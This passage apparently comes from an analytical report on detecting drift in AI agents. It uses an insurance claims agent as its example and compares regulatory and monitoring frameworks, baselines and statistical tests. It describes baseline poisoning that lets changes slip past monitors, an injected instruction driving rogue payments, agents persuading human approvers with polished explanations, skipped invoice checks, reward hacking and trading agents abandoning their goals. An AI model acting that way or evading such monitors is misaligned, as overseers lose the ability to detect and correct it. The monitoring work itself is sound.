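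The objection is right about what the numbers measure, and they do not prove that GPT-4 had become less capable. The objection matters less for change control, because customers had not approved the new habit or the new formatting. The figures are also old and do not show how often current models change.

Suppliers now offer customers more control. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, let developers name a fixed version of a model in their requests, and publish retirement dates in advance. Anthropic's policy is to give at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. Pinning a version protects the insurer against an unannounced switch to a newer model, but less well against changes to the safety filters or serving software around the model. It also works only until the supplier retires that version. Sixty days may be enough to rerun a few hundred test claims but is short for a new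 conformity assessment.

The law gives a provider of a high-risk system some leverage over the supplier of its model. Article 25(4), as the European Union amended it in 2026, requires the two to have a written agreement on the information, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply. The amendment also makes breaches of this duty subject to fines. The article doesn't expressly require notice of updates, but the insurer probably couldn't keep its underwriting agent compliant without it, so the agreement should require it.

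For the insurer, a silent update is an unapproved change until somebody there has tested the agent as a whole. One could argue that the update is not drift, since the supplier decided on it, tested it and presumably recorded it. But the supplier approved the model for customers in general, without knowing how it would behave under the insurer's instructions. The insurer can discover an unannounced change only by regularly running the same test claims and looking at the results, so it still has to measure the agent's behaviour.

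### An agent whose memory grows

Memory is a harder case for this view, because there may be no decision to record. The agent's notes changed between January and June, but the model, instructions and tools stayed the same, and neither the insurer nor the supplier released anything.

Changes to the agent's notes may count as changes to the system. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that the Act's definition of an AI system includes systems that may adapt after deployment, and they count the accumulation of memory as adaptation. Recital 128's description of learning is also broad enough to cover an agent that handles applications differently because of its notes, even though its weights are frozen. If the agent is learning in this sense, the insurer can use the exception in Article 43(4), but only for changes it determined in advance.

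The insurer can determine in advance the rule for making notes. It could permit notes about how to read a particular hospital's forms but none about groups of applicants, cap their number, and delete each after ninety days. It could then test the underwriting agent with an empty memory, a typical one and a full one. Nannini and colleagues call for memory that is "bounded, auditable, erasable". They observe that data protection law supports similar limits, and that the Spanish data protection authority wants agents' memory separated by user and purpose and kept for a strictly limited time.

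They go further and conclude that a high-risk agent whose drift nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. This is their reading of the law, and no court has ruled on it. It is persuasive, because an insurer that cannot say how its agent differs from the version it assessed cannot say that the difference leaves compliance unaffected.

Even under a good rule for notes, dozens of honest notes that the rule allows could together lead the claims agent to stop opening one garage's invoices. The insurer would then have approved the process but not the result. Testing the agent with three memories cannot cover every combination of notes that might build up over a year. The change-control view can still call the result drift, since nobody approved paying invoices unopened, but the insurer could not have detected it from a list of releases or permitted notes.

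### Approved updates with unapproved effects

A planned update can cause the same problem. Schnurr describes a hospital with four AI systems from different vendors, each feeding its output to the next. The first estimates a patient's risk before an operation. The second uses that estimate to suggest doses of anaesthetic, and the third uses it to set how sensitive its alarms are on the ward afterwards. The fourth helps allocate beds.

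The vendor of the first system then recalibrates it on a larger and more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The update follows a plan the vendor declared beforehand, so it is probably not a substantial modification. But a "high" risk score now means something slightly different. The vendors of the second and third systems never tested their systems with the new scores, so the ward alarms may get worse even though nobody has changed them.

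The patients are less safe even though every vendor's record is in order and each vendor can sincerely report that its own product is unchanged or improved. Article 72 partly addresses this problem by requiring providers to analyse interactions with other AI systems where relevant, but that would help only if the alarm vendor learned of the update.

The insurer could have this problem with a single agent. Suppose the manager approves a more accurate tool for estimating repair costs. The new estimates are a little higher, so more of them exceed £500. The agent then refers many claims that it used to pay, and customers wait longer. It would be odd to say that the manager approved the longer wait by approving the tool.

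One remedy is for each approval to state the effects the manager expects as well as the change itself. She might write that estimates for roof repairs should rise by about 5% and that the share of referrals should stay within two percentage points of its present level. If referrals jump by ten points, the insurer can treat the increase beyond two points as unapproved, even though it planned the update, and decide whether to keep it. Someone also has to be able to refuse approval, because if the manager signs off whatever the agent has started doing, the record will show no drift however badly the agent behaves.

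## How the frameworks differ and which baseline each uses

An insurer can compare its agent with a record of approved changes, but other frameworks use test results, past behaviour, written limits or the agent's goal as the baseline. The frameworks differ as much over what the insurer should do when the agent doesn't match the baseline.

| Framework | What drifts or changes | Baseline | Does the cause matter? | What to monitor | Does it bind? | Response |
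|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's AI risk framework and guidance | The system's fit with the conditions it was designed for | Design assumptions and tests before release | Partly, since drift starts in the environment | Functionality and behaviour of the system and its components | No | Make someone responsible for replacing or switching off the system |
| Rao and colleagues (NIST AI 800-4) | No general definition | None; baselines are a listed gap | No position | No requirement | No | None |
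| ISO/IEC 42001 | Performance, in the organisation's own terms | The organisation's choice | The organisation's choice | System and performance | Only by adoption or contract | Repairs, updates and support |
| OWASP entry ASI10 | The agent's behaviour | Intended function and authorised scope | Not on the broader reading | Actions, tool calls and messages between agents | No | Kill switch, withdrawal of credentials, quarantine |
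| Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Privileges, data and goals, without a definition | Approved specification and known-good behaviour | For repair, but not for containment | Inputs, outputs, internal processes and privileges | No | Alerts, pauses, tighter permissions, rollback |
| Australian Government addendum on agents | Goals, without a definition | Set goals and permitted scope | No | Each agent and the whole system, with goal drift as an optional example | Government agencies only | Fallback, rollback or shutdown |
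| IMDA's framework | Models and plans, without a definition | The user's instructions and earlier plans | No | High-risk actions first | No | Anything from a scheduled review to halting the agent |
| NIST SP 800-53 | The system's configuration | Documented configuration | Approval matters more | Changes to the configuration | US federal agencies | Review each change and approve or reject it |
| EU AI Act | Compliance or intended purpose | Initial conformity assessment | Yes, if the provider foresaw the change | Logged events and lifetime performance | High-risk systems, mostly from December 2027 | New assessment after a substantial modification |

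Four of these texts use the word "drift" without a general definition. NIST's guidance defines it, but too narrowly to cover an agent that changes because of its own notes. The EU AI Act, which has the most legal force of any text in the table, does not use the word in its rules on modification and monitoring.

The Australian addendum falls between law and advice, because the Australian Government writes that agencies using agents "are expected to apply" its best-practice guidance. The Digital Transformation Agency (2026) announced the addendum on June 4 and said authorised staff would be able to adjust, pause or stop a system.

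The most important difference between the frameworks is the baseline, which may be the agent's past conduct, a written specification or a goal. Several frameworks use more than one. The Australian Government's examples of monitoring include consistency with set goals, staying within the permitted scope, and "unexpected behaviour patterns". A pattern is usually unexpected because it differs from earlier runs, so an agency following all three examples would need all three baselines, which can give different results for the same run.

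### Building a baseline from past conduct

Security teams have long looked for intruders by checking whether an employee's account behaves as it usually does. Sharif (2026) adapts this method to AI agents in *Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA)*. He says agents produce ten to a thousand times as many events as human users.

Sharif's proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document in a series run by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. Sharif, of a company called CyberSecAI, is the only author, and the IETF has not endorsed the draft. The IETF's page for the first version, from April, lists it as an individual draft with no publication route and no responsible official. The latest version is dated August 26, 2026, and expires on February 27, 2027. It still lacks the exact format for a baseline record, and it uses "drift" several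 times without defining it. Its "MUST" requirements apply only to someone who chooses to build such a system.

The method starts with a signed record of each observable action. For a payment by the claims agent, the record would give the agent's identity, the time, the tool, the amount and whether the software allowed the call. It would also contain a sequence number and a digital fingerprint of the previous record, so that deleting a payment record would leave a detectable gap.

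New code, updated components and changes of model version also produce records. If the agent's behaviour shifts abruptly without a signed record of such a change beforehand, the monitor raises a signal. This resembles change control. A supplier's unannounced update would look suspicious, which is reasonable because the insurer cannot tell it from tampering. The test helps less with slow changes because they involve no abrupt shift.

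The monitor computes two baselines from the records, one over a rolling window and the other over a longer reference window. Sharif recommends 24 hours for the rolling window and 90 days for the reference window. Both baselines include at least the rate of events, the mix of event types, the number of different tools in use, the cost per task and the concentration of payments among recipients.

He suggests measuring concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared shares. If ten garages each receive a tenth of the payments, the index is 10 × 0.1² = 0.10. If one garage's share rises to half and the other nine split the rest equally, the index rises to 0.5² + 9 × (0.5/9)², or about 0.28. The insurer would notice the jump even if each payment looked normal.

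The monitor also compares the agent with a peer group of other agents that have a similar role or setup. If an insurer has four claims agents and only one starts searching the email archive, its behaviour stands out from that of the other three. The comparison is much weaker when all four run on the same rented model, because an unannounced update could change them all at once.

Each new event then receives a score between 0, for behaviour identical to the baseline, and 1, for the largest deviation seen during the baseline window. The score combines four components, and a weighted sum is the simplest way to do so:

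score = w₁ × event rate + w₂ × event mix + w₃ × tool choice + w₄ × difference from peers

Sharif lets whoever builds the monitor choose the weights, but they must disclose them to the people who receive its alerts. If the claims agent's first search of the archive is rated 0.9 for tool choice and 0.2 for each of the other components, equal weights give a score of about 0.38. Weights of 0.7 for tool choice and 0.1 for each of the others give 0.69. Two suppliers could therefore both follow the draft and disagree about whether the search deserves attention.

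The scale also depends on how much behaviour varied during the baseline window. A score of 1 represents the largest deviation in that window, so a single day of unusually large deviation lowers later scores.

Other rules look for patterns across several events, and each rule has a severity and a recommended response. Sharif illustrates them with an online shop's agent that normally produces eight events a minute, 40% of them payments, which are around $40 and mostly go through one payment service. An injected instruction makes the agent attempt payments of $5,000 to a new recipient through a different service, and it produces 15 events in 30 seconds, all of them payments. The monitor raises a high-severity alert and recommends suspending the agent.

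He presents this as a case of drift, but it is a hypothetical attack that lasts half a minute, and a simple spending limit would have stopped it. An agent that changed a little each week would be a much harder test of the method.

A security team or another system receives the alert and decides what to do. Once someone confirms that the agent is misbehaving, a registry must revoke its identity and those of any agents it created. Other systems may work from a stored copy of the registry, up to 24 hours old for critical uses and seven days old for other uses. A revoked agent might therefore keep paying garages for most of a day, whereas Velida's kill switch works within seconds. The draft also has no comparable procedure for deciding that a gradual change is welcome.

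### Fixed and rolling baselines

A fixed baseline does not change after the insurer approves it, while a rolling baseline is recomputed from recent behaviour. The difference matters most when an agent's behaviour changes slowly.

Suppose that when the claims agent is approved, 10% of its actions are write actions (those that change something, such as making a payment or editing a record) and the other 90% are lookups. The share of write actions then rises by one percentage point a week, reaching 36% in week 26. The insurer has set an alarm for a rise of five points. The table leaves out chance variation, which would complicate any of these alarms.

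| Week | Share of write actions | Rise over previous week | Rise over average of up to 13 previous weeks | Rise over approved baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 1 point | 1 point | 1 point |
| 5 | 15% | 1 point | 3 points | 5 points |
| 9 | 19% | 1 point | 5 points | 9 points |
| 13 | 23% | 1 point | 7 points | 13 points |
| 26 | 36% | 1 point | 7 points | 26 points |

The alarm sounds in week 5 when it compares the agent's behaviour with the approved baseline. It never sounds when it compares each week with the previous one, because no week differs much from the one before, even though more than a third of the agent's actions change something by week 26.

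A longer rolling window helps, but only up to a point. The average of the previous 13 weeks, or about 90 days, lags far enough behind for the alarm to sound in week 9. After week 13 the gap stays at seven points however far the share climbs. In general, if the share rises by r points a week and the window covers w weeks, the gap settles at

r × (w + 1) / 2

With a 13-week window the gap is 7r, so a rise of 0.7 points a week produces a gap of 4.9 points and never triggers the alarm, even though the share would rise by about 36 points over a year. Against a fixed baseline the gap after t weeks is r × t, so any steady rise eventually triggers the alarm.

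An attacker can exploit this by changing an agent's behaviour in small steps until a harmful action looks normal. Sharif calls this attack baseline poisoning and requires the longer baseline because of it. A large gap between the two baselines is itself grounds for an alert. He also wants alarm thresholds to be partly random and hidden from agents, so that a compromised agent cannot easily stay just below them.

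However, he does not say whether the 90-day window stays fixed at approval or moves forward with time. If it moves, a patient attacker can still get past the monitor. An insurer buying such a monitor should ask the supplier which window it uses.

Fixed baselines have a drawback too, because they flag improvements as well as faults. Suppose the insurer investigates in week 5 and finds that write actions are rising because the agent now records each phone call properly. The alarm will keep sounding every week until somebody approves a new baseline. If the manager approves one every month without looking closely, the fixed baseline works like a rolling one that moves in larger steps.

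The agent may even influence the manager's decision to approve a new baseline. Under ASI09, the OWASP entry on exploiting human trust, Sotiropoulos and colleagues describe operators who approved harmful actions because the agent's explanations were confident and polished. The manager should therefore look at a sample of runs before approving, and not rely on the agent's own summary of why it changed.

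### What each baseline gets wrong

Past conduct is a useful baseline because nobody has to predict what will go wrong. The insurer doesn't need a rule about email archives to notice that its agent has begun to search one. But this baseline can include faults. If the claims agent underpaid tenants from its first day, underpayment counts as normal, and an update that corrected it could set off the alarm. Sharif acknowledges that his method cannot detect an agent whose behaviour is harmful but always within its baseline. He treats monitoring as a complement to checks on the model and its components before deployment.

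Reviewers can use a written specification to identify a fault on the agent's first day, but it doesn't cover every case. Suppose the insurer's instructions cover what to pay, refer and check, but not the order in which the agent takes claims. If the agent starts taking the short ones first and families with flooded houses wait for weeks, it hasn't violated the instructions.

If the insurer allows anything the specification doesn't mention, it will miss the delay. If it forbids anything not mentioned, the monitor will catch the delay but also flag sensible requests, such as asking a customer for a clearer photograph. The stricter reading is probably worth the false alarms for payments, because there are few legitimate ways to send money, but it would be difficult to use for letters to customers.

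The EU AI Act has a similar difficulty with unforeseen changes. Recital 128, as the European Commission reproduces it, would treat a high-risk system as a new system after a change that "may affect" its compliance, whereas Article 3(23) requires an actual effect on compliance or a changed purpose. An agent with a new, untested behaviour could therefore meet the recital's standard without being shown to meet the article's. The article is the operative text and the recital only helps to interpret it, but a cautious provider would still test the behaviour before relying on the difference.

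A reviewer who judges the agent by the goal of settling claims fairly and promptly can object to the long wait for flooded families even if no rule sets the order of claims. But the goal still needs interpretation, because fairness and promptness can conflict. Someone who cares most about promptness might point out that the agent now settles more claims a day.

A more detailed written goal leaves less room for dispute. Criterion AGT.3.1 of the Australian Government's addendum requires agencies to identify tasks, goals and success criteria when they design an agent. A reviewer can later compare the agent's behaviour with these. However, precise criteria also make specification gaming more likely, which PointGuard AI lists as "reward hacking" under OWASP's rogue agents.

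### One incident under each framework

In the earlier example, a garage's accurate invoices filled the claims agent's memory with favourable notes. The agent's instructions require it to open every invoice, but by June it usually pays this garage without doing so. Staff still agree with its decisions. Nobody has edited the agent or approved the new behaviour, and no attacker is involved.

This incident's classification would depend on the framework. The Australian addendum and SP 800-53 are written for government agencies, but the table does not take this into account.

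| Framework | How it would class the unopened invoices |
|---|---|
| NIST's AI risk framework and guidance | A change in behaviour to monitor, but not drift as the guidance defines it, because the environment has not changed |
| Rao and colleagues | A question of functionality, though with no agreed threshold for acting on it |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A performance problem if the insurer counts invoice checks as part of performance |
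| OWASP entry ASI10 | A departure from the authorised function, but not clearly a rogue agent |
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Unexpected behaviour that justifies restricting the agent's power to pay |
| Australian Government addendum | A broken rule, which the addendum lists separately from goal drift |
| IMDA's framework | An unusual run that a statistical alert might catch, but hardly "model drift", since the model is the same |
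| NIST SP 800-53 | An unapproved change if the documented configuration includes memory, and otherwise no change |
| EU AI Act | Nothing for a property claims agent; for a high-risk agent, possibly a substantial modification |
| Sharif's draft | Probably normal behaviour |

The agent's conduct has clearly changed since January, but Sharif's scores (the last entry) apply to events as they arrive, and an invoice that the agent did not open produces no event. The payment looks like hundreds of earlier ones. The mix of events shifts a little, but if the garage accounts for one claim in fifty, the shift is too small to stand out.

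A rule that every payment must follow an opened invoice would catch the first omission. His draft allows rules about sequences of events, so the insurer could add this one. But somebody would have to write it, so the insurer's baseline would then include a specification as well as past conduct.

Whether the OWASP entry applies is uncertain for a different reason. Snyk describes a rogue agent as malicious or compromised, but the claims agent is neither, and every invoice so far has been correct. Indusface's reading fits better because it doesn't require an attacker. The insurer should respond before any harm occurs, because the first false invoice from this garage would go through unchecked.

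Reviewers who use the goal as the baseline could also disagree. If the goal is to pay valid claims and refer doubtful ones, the agent has met it every time. But under the Assystem researchers' formal definition, each of these runs drifts at the payment if no reference run includes paying an unopened invoice.

Which baselines can detect the fault depends on the details of the case. If the agent had skipped this garage's invoices from its first day, neither its past conduct nor the record of approved changes would help, because its behaviour would never have changed. A reviewer could still find the fault by checking its behaviour against the written instructions. If the instructions had never mentioned invoices, that check would find no breach in June, and the insurer could discover that the agent used to open the invoices only if it had kept the January runs.

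## Telling drift from a change in the tasks

If the insurer has kept the January runs, it can see that June looks different, but it can't yet tell whether the agent or the mix of claims has changed. The overall approval rate depends on both, so it can be misleading, as a worked example shows.

### Two ways to reach 78%

Suppose the claims agent receives only small and large claims. Ignoring context for the moment, its approval rate is

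P(approve) = P(small) × P(approve | small) + P(large) × P(approve | large)

In January, half the claims are small and half are large. The agent approves 90% of the small ones and 30% of the large ones, so it approves 60% overall. The table shows two ways that figure could rise to 78% by June.

| Month | Share of small claims | Small claims approved | Large claims approved | All claims approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
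| January | 50% | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| June after a hailstorm | 80% | 90% | 30% | 78% |
| June with a more lenient agent | 50% | 96% | 60% | 78% |

After a hailstorm, an AI agent that processes insurance claims receives many small claims for broken windows but handles each type of claim as before. This is distribution shift. The agent's behaviour has drifted if it receives the same mix of claims as in January but approves large ones twice as often.

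Analysts of credit scores often measure such movements with the population stability index (PSI). If p is a category's share in the baseline and q its share now,

PSI = Σ (q − p) ln(q/p)

The categories here are approval and referral. Approvals rise from 0.60 to 0.78 and referrals fall from 0.40 to 0.22, so the index is

0.18 × ln(0.78/0.60) − 0.18 × ln(0.22/0.40) ≈ 0.155

The result is the same for both versions of June because the formula uses only the overall shares. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) gives a common rule of thumb that a value below 0.1 means no substantial change and a value of 0.25 or more means a substantial one. *Metric Hub* (2026) puts the upper limit at 0.2. By either limit, 0.155 counts as a small change, which describes the lenient agent poorly.

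These limits also ignore the number of claims. The review cites Yurdakul and Naranjo, who showed that a rescaled index follows a chi-square distribution and would use that distribution's critical values instead of the rule of thumb. With two categories and n claims in each month, the rescaled value is PSI × n/2, which exceeds 3.84 by chance about 5% of the time. An index of 0.155 gives 15.5 with 200 claims a month, which is strong evidence of a change, but only 1.55 with 20 claims.

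Empty categories cause another problem. If the agent never searched the email archive in January but did in June, the index for its tool calls becomes infinite, however many searches it made.

The insurer can also compute the index for the incoming claims. It is about 0.416 after the hailstorm and zero with the lenient agent. A high value shows that the claims changed, but the agent may have changed too.

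### When the claims and the agent both change

If the hailstorm hits and the agent becomes more lenient in the same month, it approves 88.8% of claims, a rise of 28.8 percentage points. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) split a change in a model's average error into two parts in *Who experiences large model decay and why?* They first change the inputs, then the relation between inputs and outcomes. The same arithmetic works for approvals. Changing the mix of claims first adds 18 points, and then changing how the agent treats them adds the other 10.8.

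If we calculate the effects in the opposite order, the agent's leniency accounts for 18 points and the hailstorm for 10.8. Both calculations are correct, but they differ because the agent became more lenient mainly towards large claims. Those are rarer after the storm, so its leniency has less effect on the June mix of claims than on the January mix.

Economists have long dealt with this problem when explaining changes in pay. *Decomposing Wage Stagnation* (2026) uses a method that Kitagawa published in 1955. It averages the two periods and would assign 14.4 points to each cause here. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) keeps a separate interaction term, so each cause would add 18 points and their interaction would subtract 7.2.

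*Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues, 2026) found that the choice of reference group can reverse the conclusion of a related method, and that large datasets do not automatically fix this. It recommends reporting the results with each group as the reference. For drift, the January mix is usually the better reference because the insurer approved the agent based on those claims. The June mix is better for estimating how many extra payments the agent's leniency caused.

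### Comparing claims of the same type

The simplest remedy is to compare approval rates separately for small and large claims. After the hailstorm, both rates are the same as in January, whereas the lenient agent's approval rate for large claims has doubled.

Wang (2026), in *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration*, develops this comparison for credit scores that have become worse at separating good borrowers from bad ones. It has four steps:

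1. Resample the data from both periods to check whether the fall is larger than chance would explain. The investigation continues only if the whole confidence interval lies beyond the bank's threshold.
2. Set aside products that exist in only one period, and reweight the old data to match the new mix of products.
3. If a large gap remains, reweight the old data again to match the new borrowers' characteristics.
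4. Treat whatever gap is left as consistent with a fault in the model.

The last gap is only what the earlier steps failed to explain, so "consistent with" is the right phrase. Wang tested the method on simulated data. The insurer would also benefit from setting new products aside. If it starts covering electric bicycles in May, there is no January approval rate for them, so their effect on the total can't show whether the agent has drifted.

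The comparison can still mislead if the types are too coarse. Suppose all large claims are for roofs or burst pipes, and the agent approves 10% of the roof claims and 70% of the pipe claims. Its approval rate for large claims is 30% when two thirds of them are for roofs, and rises to 60% when five sixths are for pipes. The apparent leniency towards large claims could therefore come entirely from a change in the mix of claims.

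Dividing claims into narrower types helps until each type has too few claims. If the insurer divides its monthly sample of 200 into twenty types, each has about ten claims, and its approval rate can easily move by 20 points by chance.

Oda (2026), in *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators*, proposes a method that doesn't need types. To apply it to the claims agent, the insurer would pool equal numbers of January and June claims and train two classifiers to guess which month each came from. One sees only the claim, and the other also sees the agent's decision. If the decision improves the guess, the agent is treating similar claims differently. With Z for the month, X for the claim and Y for the decision,

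I(Z; X, Y) = I(Z; X) + I(Z; Y | X)

In this equation, I measures how much information the other variables give about the month. The first term on the right is the information in the claims themselves, and the last is what the agent's decision adds. After the hailstorm, the first term is about 0.051 and the last is about 0; with the lenient agent, the first is about 0 and the last is about 0.027. The insurer can estimate the last term by testing both classifiers on claims that neither was trained on and subtracting the second's error from the first's.

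In Oda's tests on 202 pairs of datasets, none of which involved AI agents, the method perfectly separated changes in the relation between inputs and labels from changes in the inputs alone. One older estimator did equally well but failed when the data had many dimensions.

The two terms can add up to at most ln 2, or about 0.69, so a large change in the claims makes a change in the agent harder to detect. If June's claims look nothing like January's, the last term will be near zero whatever the agent does. Oda recommends deferring judgement in such cases. After a severe storm, an insurer could easily mistake a value near zero for evidence that the agent hasn't changed, when there are too few comparable claims to tell.

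An average can also hide a change in one group. Singh and colleagues test whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerable amount in any sufficiently large subgroup, then look for the variables responsible. Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2025), in *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution*, likewise trace a loss of performance to a small number of features. But Singh and colleagues assume that the model stays the same. If the insurer used their formula on an agent that had changed, the formula would count errors from the agent's new behaviour and errors from a new court ruling in the same term.

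Assumptions cause similar trouble in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025), which proposes separate tests for changed inputs, concept drift and worse performance in medical models. The test for changed inputs assumes that the correct answer for each input has stayed the same, and the test for concept drift assumes that the inputs have not changed. After a hailstorm, the concept drift test could raise an alarm just because the claims were different. The proposal excludes language models.

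Some measures designed for agents don't adjust for the tasks. One of the twelve components of Rath's Agent Stability Index compares how often an agent uses each tool in successive periods. After the hailstorm, the claims agent might look up the price of glass far more often, and its stability score would fall even though it was doing its job as before. Another component avoids this problem by comparing outputs for equivalent inputs, but the index averages the components into one number.

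### Replaying the same claims

The insurer can hold the mix of claims constant, rather than adjust for it, by running a fixed set of claims through both the approved agent and the current one. Suppose half the claims in the set are small. If the hailstorm changed only the incoming claims, both agents will approve about 60% of the set. If the current agent has become more lenient, it will approve 78%.

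*RADE* (2026) suggests measuring how often two versions choose different outcomes for the same request:

D = P(g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x))

where g_t(x) is version t's outcome for request x. A difference may be an improvement, so the figure only identifies requests that somebody should inspect. It also misses changes within an outcome, for instance if both versions approve a claim but pay different sums.

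D is hard to interpret for an agent because some disagreement arises by chance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that when Chen, Zaharia and Zou put the same questions to the same model version again, its answers differed 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in another. An agent's decisions could differ much more often. If an agent has a 90% chance of approving each small claim and a 30% chance of approving each large one, two runs of it would disagree on 18% of small claims and 42% of large ones, or 30% overall. Comparing the approved agent with the lenient one gives 33.6%, only 3.6 percentage points higher, even though the lenient agent approves twice as many large claims.

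It is better to run every claim several times through each version and compare the approval rates. The insurer should also compare repeated runs of the approved agent with each other to see how much variation is normal. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) provides a test of whether a change, such as a new model, alters the distribution of outputs, and a way to estimate the size of the effect.

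If the provider has retired the approved agent's model, the insurer can use stored runs as the baseline. *AgentAssay* (2026) recommends this mainly to save money, since only the new version needs live runs, which halves their number. But the stored runs come from an agent that worked with January's tools, records and notes.

*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes two ways to handle tools when replaying an agent's run. In a live replay, the agent queries the current systems, which may return different answers because the world has changed. In a mock replay, it receives the tools' original answers. This keeps the answers constant, but only as long as the agent makes the same requests.

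*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) explains how a mock replay can fail. If a new version of the agent looks up the policy before the claim instead of after it, software that returns recorded answers in their original order gives it the wrong document, and the test fails even though the new order is harmless. If the agent does something new, there may be no recorded answer. A simulator can supply one, but it may have the same blind spots as the software that grades the results, so an apparent improvement still needs a trial on real traffic.

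*Chronicle* (2026) offers a compromise: execute chosen parts of a recorded run live and replay the rest from the record. This helps the insurer test a single repair, such as a new check before payments. The claims agent's searches of the email archive are harder to replay, because none of the January runs contains a search result to return to the agent.

Running the current agent once with January's notes in memory and once with June's would show how much the notes affect its behaviour. The insurer can't make this comparison if the software has overwritten the January notes. *DriftGuard* (2026) uses similar paired comparisons to measure how a memory affects an agent's next action, including whether it changes the choice of tool, the tool's arguments or the order of calls.

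A replay may also rely on outdated answers. After a court ruling like the one on blocked drains, an agent that still refers such claims will be wrong even though it matches the approved agent. If it now approves them, the replay will flag the change even though it is correct. Somebody therefore has to revise the expected answers when concept drift occurs. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* treats the revised set as a new version and reruns both agents on it. *RADE* also recommends testing each update on a fresh set of shifted requests alongside the fixed set.

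### A recorded update with the same figures

Now suppose the mix of claims stays equal and the claims manager decides in May that the agent refers too many claims. She writes an instruction to approve well-documented claims, has it tested, records the decision and releases the instruction. In June the agent approves 96% of small claims and 60% of large ones.

The figures are identical to the lenient agent's, with an overall rate of 78% and an index of 0.155. Neither a comparison within types nor a replay against the January agent can distinguish the two cases. One counts as a planned update rather than drift only because the change record has an entry for it.

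Even with that entry, the new instruction may not explain the whole rise, because notes in the agent's memory might have changed its behaviour in the same month. To check, the insurer could add only the new instruction to the approved agent and replay the test claims. If approvals of large claims rose to 45% instead of 60%, something else would probably account for the remaining 15 points.

### Finding the part that changed

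If a replay shows a change that the record does not explain, the insurer still has to find its source. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) checks whether a provider has altered its model by repeatedly requesting a single token, or piece of text, and testing whether the average probabilities the model assigns to tokens have shifted. This method could detect a single step of further training, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. *You've Changed* (2025) compares linguistic features of longer answers to fixed prompts. A positive result from either method shows that the model has changed, but the insurer must still replay its claims to learn whether the agent's decisions have changed too.

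A broader approach is to map how the parts of a system and its environment affect one another. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes Causal System Maps, by Leest and colleagues, which are used to divide responsibility for an observed shift among the possible causes on the map. They could help distinguish a seasonal change in claims from a fault in the program that reads invoices, if both were on the map.

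Many companies use a second language model as a judge to grade their agent's work, and the judge can change too. If the grades fall, the agent may have become worse or the judge stricter. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates these causes by having the current judge regularly regrade a fixed set of items that people have already graded. Changes in the agent or in new claims can't affect those items, so a shift in their grades must come from the judge.

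When Li replaced the judge with a different model, the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in all 60 runs. After a change to a stricter prompt, it was right in 110 of 120 runs. A common statistical test, repeated whenever a new grade arrived, raised false alarms in 75% of cases where nothing had changed, because each repetition is another chance to be wrong. Li's test limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often analysts check the results. But it doesn't separate drift from distribution shift, because Li's category of "system" drift includes changes in the incoming items.

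### What the frameworks ask for

The clearest official call for separating these causes comes from banking, and it concerns credit scores rather than agents. According to Wang, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, noted in 1997 that a model may appear to perform worse because the lender has changed its strategy. It said banks should distinguish the effects of such a change from a decline in the model before management acts.

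Rao and colleagues don't ask organisations to separate a change in the tasks from a change in the system. An insurer could also follow NIST's companion guidance by checking only the distribution of outputs, and still mistake the effect of a surge in claims after a hailstorm for drift.

The Australian Government's *Statement AGT.8* lists goal drift and changes in the environment as things agencies may monitor. Its examples of environmental changes are constraints and authorisations, not a different mix of tasks, and it gives no method for telling the effects of such changes from drift. The government's *Statement 38* requires agencies to monitor "performance and AI drift as per pre-defined metrics". An agency could choose the overall approval rate as its metric.

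The Australian Government's *Statement 37* comes closer by calling for a decision matrix to guide which component needs an update, such as the model or the knowledge base. Staff need some idea of what has changed to use the matrix sensibly, but they could complete it without ever comparing claims of the same type. An insurer that wants its supplier to report approval rates by type of claim, or to keep the approved agent available for replays, should put that in the contract.

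## Whether agents drift when nothing in them has been updated

Keeping the approved agent for replays is useful only if an agent can change without being updated. Suppose the provider still serves the same model, the insurer has not changed the instructions or tools, and the claims are of the same kinds as in January. Apart from chance, the agent's behaviour can then change only through its context, as the record grows within a run or notes build up in memory between runs.

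Experiments can show that agents misbehave in long runs without showing that they drift. If the claims agent reads a customer's letters to a lawyer at step 40, it may have lost track of its instructions by then, or it may have been ready to read such letters from the start and first come across one at step 40. To tell a change from a constant fault, an experimenter has to present the same situation early and late in a run, or after a short history and a long one, which several well-known studies of "drift" don't do.

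### A trading agent under pressure

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The instructions set one goal, either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio, and each stock served only one of these goals. Each step of the simulation was one trading quarter. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, with 20 random seeds for each setting. They scored the agents' trades, because a model's account of its own goals may be unreliable.

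In one setting, the agent traded for 30 quarters while emails from unhappy stakeholders and news about successful competitors pushed it towards the other goal. No message directly told it to switch. The score compares the share of the budget that the agent invested in line with its goal in an undisturbed run, φ_b, with the share under pressure, φ_e:

drift through actions = φ_b − φ_e

If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2. A negative result counts as zero. When the instructions only stated the goal, agents told to maximise profit scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and agents told to minimise emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Adding a few sentences that told the agent to pursue only its goal and ignore the other goal nearly eliminated the problem.

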